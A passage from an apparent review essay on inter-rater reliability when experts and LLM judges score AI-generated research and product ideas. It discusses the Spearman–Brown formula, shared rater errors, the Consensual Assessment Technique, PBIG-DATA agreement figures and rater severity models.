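Ruan and colleagues say the experts agreed little about feasibility because it is subjective and difficult to judge from a short description. The experts disagreed widely about some ideas. Their six feasibility scores for one proposal, a neural network that would adjust its level of detail to different parts of a problem, were 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7.

But the experts' ratings were hardly noisier for feasibility than for originality, with error variances of 1.91 and 1.79. Reliability was lower for feasibility mainly because the ideas varied less in feasibility. The variance of their true scores was only 0.26, compared with 1.39 for originality. If the ideas had varied as much in feasibility as in originality, the single-rater reliability for feasibility would have been 0.42 with the same rating errors.

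It makes sense that the ideas varied so little, because most of them proposed combining neural networks with established numerical methods, and a specialist could reasonably think them all about equally practical. The clearest exception was a "quantum-inspired" network from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which got feasibility scores from 3 to 5 and the highest average for originality. Without that idea, the panel's reliability for feasibility drops from 0.45 to 0.08, so almost all the measurable agreement about feasibility was about that idea.

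Agreement about originality was more robust, but a few easy cases raised it too. Four ideas from two Qwen 2.5 models were little more than suggestions to use machine learning on equations with many variables. They averaged 3.1 for originality, compared with 5.6 for the other ideas. Without these four, the panel's reliability is 0.68 and a single expert's is 0.26.

### How the benchmark used the ratings

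Ruan and colleagues took the correlations in the last column of the first table as support for using LLM judges, particularly for originality, but urged caution about the benchmark's feasibility scores. The caution is justified, because without the quantum-inspired idea the correlation for feasibility falls from 0.57 to 0.29, which could easily be chance with 21 ideas.

The experts' average rating for clarity was fairly reliable but correlated only weakly with the LLM judges' average, so noise in the experts' ratings can't explain much of the disagreement. The LLM judges may have applied a different standard of clear writing.

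The validation also made the LLM judges look slightly more reliable than they are in normal use, because it averaged the scores of every eligible judge on the panel. The benchmark normally uses three judges per idea, so its scores are noisier. Feasibility nevertheless has the same weight as originality in the benchmark's combined score. Researchers still use LiveIdeaBench to compare systems, including in *SciAtlas* (2026), which kept the original panel of ten judges, and *AgentPanel* (2026).

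One keyword is also a narrow basis for a benchmark that covers 22 scientific disciplines. Ideas in chemistry or medicine might vary more in feasibility, since one might need a laptop and another a ten-year trial. Experts there could then reach a much higher reliability for feasibility without being any better at judging it. Reliability for originality could be lower in a field whose ideas are all similar, even if the experts were no worse at judging it. Still, the language-processing researchers whose reviews Yu and colleagues reanalysed agreed about feasibility just as little as the experts on differential equations.

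### When raters share their errors

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) points out that the Spearman–Brown formula assumes added raters are interchangeable with the existing ones. The formula would therefore not apply to a panel of 29 made by adding 23 engineers to the six mathematicians. It also assumes that raters' errors are independent, which is harder to check.

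Two of the 22 ideas illustrate both kinds of error. Amazon's Nova Lite wrote nearly the same proposal twice, with the first two sentences identical. One expert gave the two versions 3 and 7 for originality, and another gave them 1 and 7 for clarity. Averaging reduces errors like these. But five of the six experts scored the same version higher for originality and the sixth scored the two equally, so the averages still differed, at 4.7 and 6.3.

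The order of the ideas might explain this. The team randomized the order, but the paper doesn't say whether each expert got a different one. If all the experts read the higher-scoring version first, the other would have looked like a repeat to all of them. That error wouldn't cancel out across experts, and the formula would count it as part of the true score because the experts agree on it.

If the errors of k raters each have variance S, and any two raters' errors have a positive correlation c, the variance of the average error is S(1 + (k − 1)c)/k. This never falls below c·S, however many raters there are. The panel's average is as precise as the average of k / (1 + (k − 1)c) independent raters, a number that never exceeds 1/c.

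Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured shared errors among nine language models that judged whether one sentence followed from another. A hundred people had labelled each item, so Kohli could treat the majority's answer as correct and count each model's errors. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The nine judges were therefore equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and an unlimited number with the same correlation would be equivalent to 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten other LLM judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. There is no answer key for an idea's originality, so nobody can measure raters' shared errors in the same way. Those errors look like agreement, and they raise r and the panel's reliability.

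Two panels can also each be reliable but measure different things. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, reanalysed the scores that three experts and five crowdworkers had given to 1,600 news summaries. For coherence, the experts' average score had a reliability of 0.79 and the crowdworkers' had 0.83, but the two averages correlated at only 0.04. The experts had seen one another's first scores before giving their final ones, which may have raised their reliability. Adding more people to either panel would have made its average more reliable but no closer to the other panel's.

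### The Consensual Assessment Technique

Creativity researchers have relied on panel averages for decades. In 1982 the psychologist Teresa Amabile formalized the practice as the Consensual Assessment Technique, which treats a product as creative to the extent that suitable observers independently agree that it is. Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller (2011), in *Consensual Assessment*, set out its main rules:

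- Judges know the field but get no definition of creativity and no training from the researcher.
- They work alone and see the products in different random orders.
- They compare the products with one another instead of with the best work in the field.
- In a new kind of task, they also rate other qualities, such as technical skill, so that the researcher can check whether creativity is distinct from them.

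If the judges' scores are reliable enough, the researcher averages them. Amabile originally calculated that reliability with the Spearman–Brown formula.

The best argument for the technique is that creativity has no standard apart from the judgement of people who know the field. Prize juries and grant panels already work this way. If a researcher wrote a definition and trained judges to apply it, high agreement might show only that the training had worked. When untrained judges who have never conferred rank poems similarly, their scores must reflect something in the poems or in a culture the judges share. Hennessey and colleagues report reliable ratings of collages, haiku, stories and computer programs. Teachers in the United States, Saudi Arabia, China and South Korea also agreed well when judging work by local children. Ratings of the collages' creativity were mostly unrelated to ratings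 of their technical quality, so the judges weren't just rewarding skilful work.

The technique was also designed for experiments that compare products created under different conditions. Those comparisons need a reliable average rating across judges, so the reliability of any single judge matters little.

*Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?* (2025), which applies the technique to LLM judges, reports that panels have about ten judges on average and often reach reliabilities of 0.7 to 0.9. For ten judges, the usual minimum of 0.70 corresponds to a single-judge reliability of 0.19, and 0.90 corresponds to 0.47. A panel can therefore be well above the minimum even when any two of its members often disagree.

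Cseh and Jeffries (2019), in *A Scattered CAT*, a critical review of the technique, warn that researchers can unintentionally inflate consensus by adding judges. They are right about consensus. A larger panel does make the average rating more repeatable, but a repeatable average does not show that the judges share a view.

Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008) asked ten published poets and 106 college students to rate about 200 short science-fiction poems for *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*. The students' average rating looked more reliable, at 0.94 compared with 0.83 for the poets, but only because there were more students. Adjusted to a panel of ten, the students' reliability fell to 0.58. These figures imply a reliability of about 0.12 for a single student and about 0.33 for a single poet. The correlation between the two groups' average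 ratings was only 0.22.

That result is awkward for the claim by Hennessey and colleagues that reliability in this method is, by definition, the same as validity. Both panels were reliable, but they can't both have been measuring the same creativity. Defenders can fairly reply that students were not suitable judges of poetry, but then someone has to decide who is suitable before the reliability figure means anything. The choice matters among professionals too. In one of Amabile's own collage studies, artists' average ratings correlated at 0.65 with art teachers' and at 0.44 with psychologists'.

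An average can also hide a real division within a panel. Suppose three of the six mathematicians valued new theory and the other three valued new applications. An idea strong on one and weak on the other would get the same middling average as an idea all six found mediocre. The formula would count this division as error, even if it reflected stable differences in the experts' standards. *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-judge for Personalized Creative Judgment* (2025) makes a similar objection to settling creativity by majority vote. *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?* (2025) found that even judges who agreed on a score often reached it by different reasoning.

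## Business and technical experts scoring AI product ideas

Averaging a panel's scores is harder to defend when its members value different things in an idea, as engineers and business consultants may. Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, found that such experts often agreed no better than chance when scoring AI product ideas. They argue that most of this disagreement comes from each expert applying a fairly consistent personal standard, rather than from random error.

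The PBIG-DATA dataset contains 307 ideas based on 116 US patents in language processing, computer science and materials chemistry. Several AI systems wrote the ideas for a 2025 contest, which asked for products that a company could launch within three years. Each idea has a title and three short texts that describe the product, how it uses the patent and how it differs from existing products.

All the experts first scored specificity, meaning how clearly the text describes a product, and stopped there if an idea got less than 3 out of 4. The business experts then scored customer need and market size. The technical experts scored technical validity (whether the patented technology could deliver the product), innovativeness and competitive advantage, but stopped if technical validity got only 1 out of 4. In all, the experts gave 3,109 scores.

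The paper lists 12 experts in language processing, 11 in computer science and 4 in materials chemistry, but it probably counts some people in more than one field. The contest report, *Overview of PBIG Shared Task at AgentScen 2025* (Hirota, Ohkuma and colleagues, 2025), lists only 12 experts for the first two fields together. Five of the contest's organizers were the technical experts, and seven consultants from the company Stockmark were the business experts. Four materials experts did both jobs in the third field, which would make 16 people in total.

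The table gives Krippendorff's α for each dimension, taken from *PBIG-DATA* (2026), the team's companion paper in Japanese. The paper separates products for businesses from products for consumers.

| Dimension | Language processing | Computer science | Materials chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.06 | −0.11 | 0.04 |
| Technical validity | −0.03 | −0.40 | −0.28 |
| Innovativeness | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
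| Competitive advantage | −0.08 | 0.24 | −0.02 |
| Need (businesses) | −0.23 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Need (consumers) | too few scores | −0.20 | −0.22 |
| Market size (businesses) | 0.48 | −0.31 | 0.08 |
| Market size (consumers) | too few scores | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Most values are near zero or negative, but innovativeness reached at least 0.33 in every field. This is surprising, because whether a technology suits a product seems a more factual question than whether the product is original. *PBIG-DATA* suggests that technical validity is harder to agree on because it depends on many details of the patent and the idea, while innovativeness is an overall impression. Two engineers who check different details could easily disagree. The ideas may instead have differed more in innovativeness than in technical validity, as the ideas about differential equations differed more in originality than in feasibility.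 Neither paper separates real variation between ideas from rating error, so the data don't show which explanation is right.

The individual figures are also very uncertain. Each idea received an average of 1.7 expert scores per dimension, and α can use only ideas with at least two. The companion paper left out cases with a sample below ten, but some of the samples it kept may be barely larger. With ten pairs of scores, a true α of zero would produce a value beyond ±0.33 about a third of the time. Such figures can be unstable. The contest report gave an α of 0.78 for technical validity in computer science, compared with −0.40 later, and −0.80 for competitive advantage, compared with 0.24 later.

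The α of 0.48 for market size in language processing could therefore easily be due to chance, especially since α was −0.31 in computer science. The result for innovativeness is more reliable because it recurs in three fields. If its true α were zero in every field, three values this high would occur about once in 200 tries, even with ten ideas per field.

### Strict and lenient experts

Some experts seem stricter than others, which is part of the argument that experts apply consistent personal standards. Hirota and colleagues averaged each expert's scores on each dimension and found wide differences between experts, especially for need and market size. Some of these differences must come from the ideas themselves, because the experts didn't all score the same ones, and an expert who happened to receive weak ideas would look strict.

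Still, severity alone can push α below zero. Take two experts who score the same ideas. As before, V is the variance of the ideas' true scores and S is the variance of one expert's errors. If d is the gap between the two experts' average scores, and α uses squared differences, then

α ≈ (V − d²/4) / (V + S + d²/4)

With V = 0.16 and S = 0.25, two equally strict experts have an α of 0.39. If one expert scores every idea one point lower, α drops to −0.14, even though each expert's ranking of the ideas is unchanged. So a negative α in the table doesn't necessarily mean that the experts ranked the ideas in opposite orders.

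Screening out weak ideas can also lower α by reducing V. In the same example, halving V lowers the equally strict experts' α from 0.39 to 0.24. But screening explains little of the pattern in PBIG-DATA. Experts scored specificity before any screening and still didn't agree about it, while the ideas scored for innovativeness had passed both screens. The low agreement on specificity may have come from its scale. The two lowest scores were for text that was unreadable or barely conveyed an idea, which language models seldom write, so most scores were probably 3 or 4.

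Researchers who want to correct for severity often use a many-facet Rasch model, which estimates it together with the quality of the texts. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), which fits the model to ratings of summaries, gives this form:

log [P(score c + 1) / P(score c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ

Here θ is the quality of the text, ρ is the rater's severity, δ is how hard it is to get a high score on that dimension, and τ is how hard it is to move from score c to the next one up. If θ is 1 and δ and τ are 0, a rater of average severity (ρ = 0) deciding between a 3 and a 4 chooses the 4 about 73% of the time, and a strict one (ρ = 1.5) about 38% of the time. Fitting the model to all the scores at once estimates each text's quality, adjusted for the raters' severity.

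*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applies this approach to human ratings of AI output. It also considers centrality, a rater's tendency to give scores near the middle of the scale.

The correction relies on the strong assumption that each rater has a single severity. *Rating the Raters* (2026) explains that work in the Rasch tradition requires the data to fit the model, not the other way round. An engineer who is strict about medical products but lenient about software doesn't fit, and neither do two consultants who value different things. For such cases, *Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* (2026) offers a model that groups raters with similar perspectives and estimates a separate score for each text within each group. The paper uses it to score how racist texts are. Either model would be hard to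 apply to PBIG-DATA, where few ideas have several scores on the same dimension.

### Agreement about the better half

Hirota and colleagues tried to account for differences in severity by comparing which ideas each expert scored above their own median. For each pair of experts with at least ten ideas in common, they calculated the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of ideas both experts scored above their medians divided by the number at least one of them did. This similarity was often higher than α, and they concluded that experts share some sense of which ideas are stronger, even when their exact scores differ.

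Unlike α, the Jaccard similarity is well above 0 when experts agree only by chance. Two experts who each pick 50 of 100 ideas at random will have about 25 picks in common and about 75 different ideas between them, a similarity of 0.33. If both rate only ten ideas and pick half at random, about one pair of experts in ten will reach 0.67 or more.

If both experts pick exactly half of the ideas, a Jaccard similarity J can be converted to Cohen's kappa:

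κ = (3J − 1) / (1 + J)

The overlaps in the paper, with approximate kappas in parentheses, include 0.33 (0) and 0.43 (0.20) in computer science, 0.42 (0.18) in materials chemistry and 0.71 (0.66) in language processing. Some of the experts' agreement about the better ideas was therefore beyond chance, but much of it was weak.

Even these kappas may be too high. On a four-point scale, many ideas tie at the median, and if tied ideas count as above it, the "better half" can be much more than half. Two experts who each pick 70% of the ideas at random would have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.54. The paper's figures for LLM judges suggest that the above-median groups were larger than half. On technical validity, one type of judge put only 45.5% of an expert's top half in its own top half, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. Two exact halves with that overlap would have a Jaccard similarity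 of 0.29, but the paper reports 0.59 for the above-median ideas.

The contest's history is also evidence against a widely shared sense of quality. Hirota, Ohkuma and colleagues first asked experts which of two ideas was better, a comparison that doesn't depend on how harshly each expert scores. Agreement was so low that the researchers switched to scores. The experts must often have disagreed about which idea was better, and not only about how generously to score them.

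### LLM judges that imitate one expert

If experts do have stable standards, an expert's past scores should help to predict that expert's next one. Hirota and colleagues tested this with three kinds of LLM judge, all of which received the patent, the idea and the scoring guide:

- a judge with no examples
- an aggregate judge, which also saw up to nine ideas scored by other experts
- a personalized judge, which saw up to nine ideas scored by the expert whose score it had to predict

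The examples came from the same field and dimension as the new idea, but never from the same patent.

The main experiment used four Qwen3 models of different sizes. Without examples, their agreement with the experts was near zero on many dimensions. Examples scored by other experts usually improved agreement, and examples scored by the same expert usually improved it more, although *PBIG-DATA* notes that some of the smaller models did worse with these personal examples. The table shows results from repeating the test with GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, beside a measure from the main experiment that does not take severity into account.

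| Dimension | α with the expert (GPT-5 mini): aggregate → personalized | Share of the expert's top half also in the judge's: aggregate → personalized |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | −0.08 → 0.08 | 59% → 64% |
| Technical validity | −0.04 → −0.01 | 46% → 62% |
| Innovativeness | 0.24 → 0.23 | 68% → 56% |
| Competitive advantage | −0.03 → −0.12 | 66% → 64% |
| Need | 0.19 → 0.40 | 61% → 62% |
| Market size | 0.05 → 0.26 | 49% → 67% |

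Personal examples can raise α just by showing the judge how strict the expert is. In the paper's example, an expert gave 2 out of 5 for innovativeness to a plan to use a patented method of customizing software screens in medical records. The personalized judge also gave it a 2, while the aggregate judge gave it a 4. The two judges described the idea in much the same terms, and Hirota and colleagues attributed the difference in scores to the judges' different thresholds for innovation.

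The right-hand column is a better test of whether the experts' standards differ in more than severity, because scoring every idea lower doesn't change which ideas are in the top half. Across the six dimensions, the personalized judge averages 62% and the aggregate judge 58%, where chance is 50%. The paper gives no margin of error for this small lead, most of which comes from technical validity and market size. The lead almost disappears for need, so the large improvement in α on that dimension may well reflect severity.

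The experts agreed most on innovativeness, where other experts' scores were a better guide than an expert's own. They agreed least on technical validity, where only an expert's own scores helped. This would be expected if engineers share a standard for innovativeness but each have their own for technical validity. Technical validity is therefore the best evidence for the paper's argument, although the personalized GPT-5 mini judge still had an α of about zero on that dimension.

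Hirota and colleagues also had the judges explain their scores. When two experts agreed more, their personalized judges gave more similar explanations (a correlation of 0.31). The other judges showed almost no such relationship. The researchers take this as a sign that the personalized judges captured how the experts reason. However, the experts didn't write these explanations, and the correlation might partly reflect how strict the experts were. Two equally strict experts would tend to have a higher α, and their judges, having seen similarly low scores, might write similarly critical comments.

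*Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-judge for Personalized Creative Judgment* reports larger gains on the stories from *Art or Artifice?*. Its judges had kappas of 0.36 to 0.43 with individual experts, compared with 0.11 to 0.17 for ordinary fine-tuning. But the formula for the method's key input includes the expert's written explanation of the verdict that the judge has to predict. If the expert complained of clichés, for example, the verdict is easy to guess. Removing the part of the training that taught the model to distinguish between experts also made no difference to the results. The gains are therefore weak evidence that the model learned each expert's standards.

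### Keeping disagreement or averaging it

The idea that low agreement can be legitimate is older than these judges. *Rethinking the Agreement in Human Evaluation Tasks* (Amidei, Piwek and Willis, 2018) questioned the common belief that human evaluations are more valuable the more the raters agree. *Agreement is overrated* (Amidei, Piwek and Willis, 2019) reviewed 135 papers on computer-generated language and found that only 24 reported agreement. Most of the reported values fell below Krippendorff's standard. The paper argues that people differ in background and in how they interpret language, so two readers can hold different but equally valid opinions of a text. If researchers train raters to suppress those differences, developers may build systems that suit only one kind of reader.

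They propose reporting a correlation alongside the agreement coefficient, to show whether raters follow a consistent pattern relative to one another. In a set of 5,822 image descriptions, three experts had a Fleiss' κ of 0.52. But when the experts disagreed, the second consistently scored higher than the first, and the third higher than the second. The correlation between their scores, measured by Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, was 0.98.

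This is a good way to detect severity, but gamma exaggerates the consistency because it ignores ties. In a pilot study with ten questions about paragraphs of text, native English speakers had a perfect gamma for fluency and a κ below 0.4. On a yes/no scale like the one for fluency, judges can get a perfect gamma with very little evidence that they rank items the same way. Suppose one judge calls nine of the ten questions fluent, and another calls only five of those nine fluent and rejects the rest. Gamma is 1 and κ is 0.2, but the only evidence of a shared order is that both rejected the same question. Amidei and colleagues also recommend having the judges score the same items again later, which would test the consistency of the PBIG-DATA experts much more directly than an LLM's predictions do.

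The best evidence that disagreement contains useful information comes from outside AI. In *Disagreement Predicts Startup Success*, Gius (2025) studied 2,650 startups in 67 venture competitions. Startups whose judges disagreed more went on to raise more funding, earn more revenue and have more successful exits, especially if their propositions were distinctive. Pure rating error shouldn't predict any of these outcomes. Gius argues that unconventional ideas divide judges and also face less competition, and finds no support for the alternative explanation that judges disagree more about risky ventures. It is unknown whether the same is true of AI-written ideas, since nobody has turned the PBIG-DATA ideas into companies.

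In practice, a company still needs one ranking to decide which ideas to fund, and a personalized judge for each expert only reproduces their disagreement faster. The contest's organizers published rankings of the competing systems despite the low agreement. They compared pairs of ideas using scores from the same expert, which removes the effect of some experts scoring more harshly than others. The rankings still depend on who was on the panel, because experts value different things.

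That suggests treating differences in severity separately from differences in standards. Correcting for severity before ranking ideas loses little information, because it keeps each expert's order of preference. Averaging across different standards gives each one equal weight, and the company should make that choice knowingly. Hirota and colleagues recommend showing the disagreement to decision-makers. If one engineer gives an idea a 1 for technical validity and another gives it a 4, a manager would learn more by asking them why than from the average of 2.5.

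## Why experts disagree about creativity, and where the cases differ

The six main cases used different scales, panels and coefficients, so most of their agreement figures can't be compared directly.

| Study | AI texts | Experts per text | Scale | Coefficient | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Product concepts | 2 | 0–2 | Cohen's κ | 14 values above 0.21, 4 above 0.41, with no breakdown by criterion |
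| Si and colleagues | Research ideas | 2–4 | 1–10 | α; correlation between reviewers | α: novelty 0.24; correlation: novelty 0.26, feasibility 0.12 |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues | Literary excerpts | 3 | Choice of two texts | Fleiss' κ | Prompted: quality 0.41, style 0.58; fine-tuned: quality 0.67, style 0.54 |
| Kim and colleagues | Criticisms of papers | 2 | Two or three labels | Cohen's κ | AI criticisms: correctness 0.47, significance 0.22, evidence 0.29 |
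| Ruan and colleagues | Ideas about equations | 6 | 1–10 | ICC for one expert | Originality 0.44, feasibility 0.12, clarity 0.37 |
| Hirota and colleagues | Product ideas from patents | 1.7 on average | Four or five points | α | Innovativeness 0.33 to 0.47, technical validity −0.40 to −0.03, need −0.23 to 0.05, market size −0.31 to 0.48 |

Comparing criteria within one study is usually safest, because the experts and texts stay much the same. The comparison is still imperfect, because the prevalence effect lowers κ more for some criteria than for others.

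The three studies that scored novelty on an ordered scale and used a coefficient that gives partial credit for near misses are the most comparable, but even they need an adjustment. The figures for the equation ideas leave out differences in strictness between experts, while the other two studies' figures count them as disagreement. Counting them lowers the reliability of a single expert's ratings of the equation ideas to about 0.36 for originality and 0.10 for feasibility. The values for novelty are then 0.24 for research ideas, 0.36 for equation ideas and 0.33 to 0.47 for product ideas, and sampling error could explain the differences. The values for feasibility, which the product study called technical validity, are 0.12 for research ideas, 0.10 for equation ideas and below zero for product ideas.

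The other three studies don't fit this comparison. Plain Cohen's κ counts near misses as full disagreements. The κ for literary excerpts depends on how different the two texts were, and the κ for criticisms depends on how many were correct. So the table doesn't show that writers agree more about prose than engineers do about products.

### No criterion is always the hardest

In those three studies, experts agreed more about novelty than about feasibility. Two others found that novelty was the least reliable criterion.

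In *LDC*, Li, Jing and colleagues (2024) trained language models to balance novelty, feasibility and effectiveness in research ideas. Fifteen machine-learning experts then rated ideas based on 30 papers, with three experts per idea. Fleiss' κ was 0.41 for novelty, 0.70 for feasibility and 0.65 for effectiveness.

These values are surprisingly high. The novelty scale came from Si and colleagues' study, in which two reviewers gave an idea the same novelty score only about 20% of the time. Fleiss' κ counts a 6 and a 7 as a complete disagreement, so a κ of 0.70 on a ten-point scale would normally require identical scores in about three-quarters of the pairs. The team may have grouped the scores before calculating κ, but the paper doesn't report this. The experts also took only about three minutes per evaluation, compared with half an hour in Si and colleagues' study, and quick readers may rely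 on the same surface cues. Agreement was highest for feasibility, but large differences between the systems can't explain this, because their average feasibility scores ranged only from 5.6 to 6.4, compared with 4.2 to 5.7 for novelty.

The second study concerns hackathons, short events where teams build prototypes. In *How Do Hackathons Foster Creativity?*, Falk, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked two people who had organized and judged hackathons to score 30 human-made projects from 1 to 5. When the researchers merged the scores into two groups (1–3 and 4–5), Cohen's κ was 0.18 for novelty and 0.53 for usefulness.

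With 30 projects, each figure is uncertain by about 0.3 in either direction, so the difference could be due to chance. Agreement was still higher for usefulness (0.22) than for novelty (0.16) when the researchers added four language models as raters. Falk and colleagues suggest that the two human raters shared criteria for usefulness, and cite earlier work in which judges of complex projects, such as urban plans, paid more attention to usefulness than to novelty.

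The reasons for disagreement therefore depend on the particular experts, questions and texts, and neither novelty nor feasibility is generally harder to agree on.

### Different knowledge of earlier work

An expert scoring novelty has to compare a text with earlier work, and two experts rarely know the same work. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) asked three doctoral students to score 20 AI-written ideas about language processing for two kinds of novelty. For local novelty, the students compared each idea with the eight papers the model had received when writing it. For global novelty, they compared it with existing research more broadly, and they also received five recent papers from a web search.

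The average rank correlation between two students was 0.42 for local novelty and 0.14 for global novelty. This may be because students all compared an idea with the same papers when judging local novelty, but also drew on their own reading when judging global novelty.

This evidence is weak because a correlation based on 20 ideas has a standard error of roughly 0.23, and all three students belonged to the research group that ran the study. The correlation of 0.14 between students' scores for global novelty is also probably an underestimate. If it were correct, the average of three students' scores would have a reliability of only 0.33, and even a perfect judge's scores should correlate with that average at no more than the square root of 0.33, or about 0.57. The study's LLM judge reached 0.50, which would make it almost perfect. More likely, the students agreed somewhat better than the small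 sample suggests.

Experts also need to judge novelty as of the same date. Falk and colleagues point out that a project can lose its novelty as similar ones appear. The projects they studied came from a database of hackathons held between 2009 and 2024, so one rater might judge an early project by the standards of its time while another compares it with today's apps.

### Forecasts from a short text

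Scores for feasibility, usefulness and effectiveness are often predictions. The effectiveness scale in *LDC* runs from "extremely unlikely" to "definitely effective", and its feasibility scale, like Si and colleagues', measures whether someone could carry out the idea in one to two months. A short text leaves out much of what an expert needs to know, such as which data the project would use and how skilled the researcher would be. Two experts who make different assumptions about these details can give different scores even if they agree about everything in the text.

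In Si and colleagues' study, the first scores barely predicted the scores after execution. This may be partly because raters guessed at missing details, although both sets of scores were also noisy.

Agreement can be much higher when the answer is in the text. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026) tests whether a research idea is specified well enough to implement. Annotators reached a Cohen's κ of 0.84 on 163 real examples and 0.92 on 200 synthetic ones. These values are high partly because the mix of examples was favourable. Raw agreement was 92% and 96%, which implies that chance agreement was 50% and about half of the examples were ready to implement. If nine in ten had been ready, 92% agreement would have produced a κ of only 0.56.

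Experts agree less when they have to make a judgement, even one that involves no forecast. In *Research Design Tracking and Assessment for the Social Sciences* (2026), three experts read 24 papers written by people. Krippendorff's α was 0.92 for identifying the research design and 0.75 for assessing how credibly the researchers had applied it. Even 0.75 is far higher than the α for most criteria in the studies of AI ideas. Having complete papers to read may have helped the experts agree, but the tasks also differ in other ways.

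Forecasting can't explain every result. In *LDC*, the experts agreed best about feasibility and effectiveness, the two criteria that required a prediction.

### Scales with more points

Some disagreement comes from how κ is calculated. When Falk and colleagues used all five scores instead of sorting them into two groups, κ fell from 0.18 to 0.04 for novelty and from 0.53 to 0.12 for usefulness. The raters' scores were the same, but a 4 and a 5 now counted as a disagreement instead of a match.

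The next table shows how strong this effect can be when two raters' impressions follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.5, and both raters use every available score equally often.

| Available scores | Identical scores | Unweighted κ | Quadratically weighted κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 49% | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 32% | 0.15 | 0.45 |

The raters' impressions are equally similar in every row. A finer scale raises weighted κ because it records more about those impressions, but it lowers unweighted κ because exact matches become rarer.

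The same model predicts that the hackathon raters' κ would fall to about 0.07 for novelty and 0.28 for usefulness. The actual κ for novelty was close to the prediction, but κ for usefulness fell further, perhaps by chance. Among the six main cases, this problem mostly affects the GPT-3 product concepts, because the experts rating them used a three-point scale and the paper reports Cohen's κ without mentioning weights.

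A scale can also combine two questions. In Hirota and colleagues' study, the scales for need and market size ran from 0 to 3, but a 0 could mean that an idea was not a product for businesses at all. Two experts might agree that many people need a product but disagree about whether it is for businesses or consumers. One could then give it a 0 and the other a 3.

### Texts that are too similar

Experts can't reliably rank ideas that hardly differ, which was the main reason the feasibility scores for the equation ideas were so unreliable.

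Screening out weak ideas beforehand can make expert ratings much less reliable. Suppose a perfect filter had removed the less original half of the equation ideas. If originality follows a bell curve, the variance of the true scores would fall by 64%, and the reliability of one expert's ratings would drop from 0.44 to 0.22. Si and colleagues' program ranked thousands of ideas before reviewers saw the highest-ranked ones, and this selection may have had a similar but weaker effect.

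AI output can also be repetitive. Kim and colleagues found that pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their criticisms of a paper, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers. Wang and colleagues found that ideas a model generated from one set of papers were 6% to 18% less diverse than ideas it generated without any papers. If a study asks one model for many ideas from the same material, the ideas may be too similar for experts to tell apart.

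None of these studies gave the same experts both a varied and a uniform set of texts, which would have tested this directly. The closest evidence comes from ratings that nearly all fall at one end of a scale, as when scientists called most criticisms correct.

### Different meanings of originality

Two experts can notice the same qualities in an idea but give them different weights. The study *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?* asked 72 people with science or engineering degrees to rate students' solutions to design problems, such as how to increase the use of renewable energy. The raters scored each solution's originality, then three related qualities: remoteness (how far it was from everyday ideas), uncommonness and cleverness.

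About half of the raters first saw three example solutions with scores of 1, 3 and 5. For these raters, originality was less closely related to remoteness, and they made fewer comparisons with other ideas in their explanations. The researchers suggest that raters without examples had to search their memories for similar solutions, which drew their attention to how unusual each rated solution was. Raters with examples may have had more attention left for cleverness, although the rise in the correlation between cleverness and originality was not significant.

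The three examples changed what the raters looked for but did not make them significantly more accurate. The raters' originality scores correlated at 0.47 with reference scores from trained raters, compared with 0.44 without examples.

The correlations among the ratings of originality and the three qualities ranged from 0.45 to 0.67. If two experts saw exactly the same remoteness and cleverness in every solution, but one defined originality as remoteness and the other as cleverness, their originality scores would correlate only about that well, even with no carelessness or random error.

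The examples had a different effect on two small language models. Their originality scores became more accurate but also began to correlate with the three qualities, at up to 0.99. The models had almost stopped distinguishing between remote and clever solutions, so agreement between such models might not mean that they assessed these qualities separately.

### Experts who disagree with themselves

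An expert's own scores also change over time. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, measured this with 63 researchers from six departments at Duke University. Each researcher rated six AI-generated ideas and one idea based on a recent paper by other people in their field. After a median of 23 days, they rated six new ideas and the idea from the paper again. They did not know in advance that it would be repeated.

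The researchers rated overall quality on a scale from 0 to 10, and the ICC between the first and second ratings was 0.59 (95% interval 0.35 to 0.76). They also rated eight specific qualities on three- or four-point scales. The table shows quadratically weighted κ for six of them.

| Quality | κ between first and second ratings | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptability | 0.63 | 0.38 to 0.78 |
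| Originality | 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.77 |
| Effectiveness | 0.54 | 0.33 to 0.71 |
| Implementability | 0.52 | 0.24 to 0.74 |
| Applicability | 0.42 | 0.17 to 0.65 |
| Clarity | 0.28 | 0.02 to 0.54 |

Raters agreed least on clarity, although judging it seems to require the least outside knowledge. The intervals are wide, and the ideas may have differed little in clarity, since all of them came from published papers.

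Zhang and colleagues calculate that a researcher's score for overall quality would have to change by about 4.4 points, nearly half of the scale, before one could be confident that the change was more than random error. If one expert gives a 5 and another gives an 8, the gap may therefore be no larger than the gap between one expert's ratings on two different days.

These figures seem to be a rough upper limit on agreement between experts, because someone who can't reproduce their own scores is unlikely to match another person's. The limit isn't strict because each researcher rated a different repeated idea. A consistently strict researcher would give a low score both times, which raises the ICC, but the same strictness lowers agreement with other people. Memory of the first rating could also raise the ICC, while the repeated ideas may have been unusually similar in quality, which would lower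 it.

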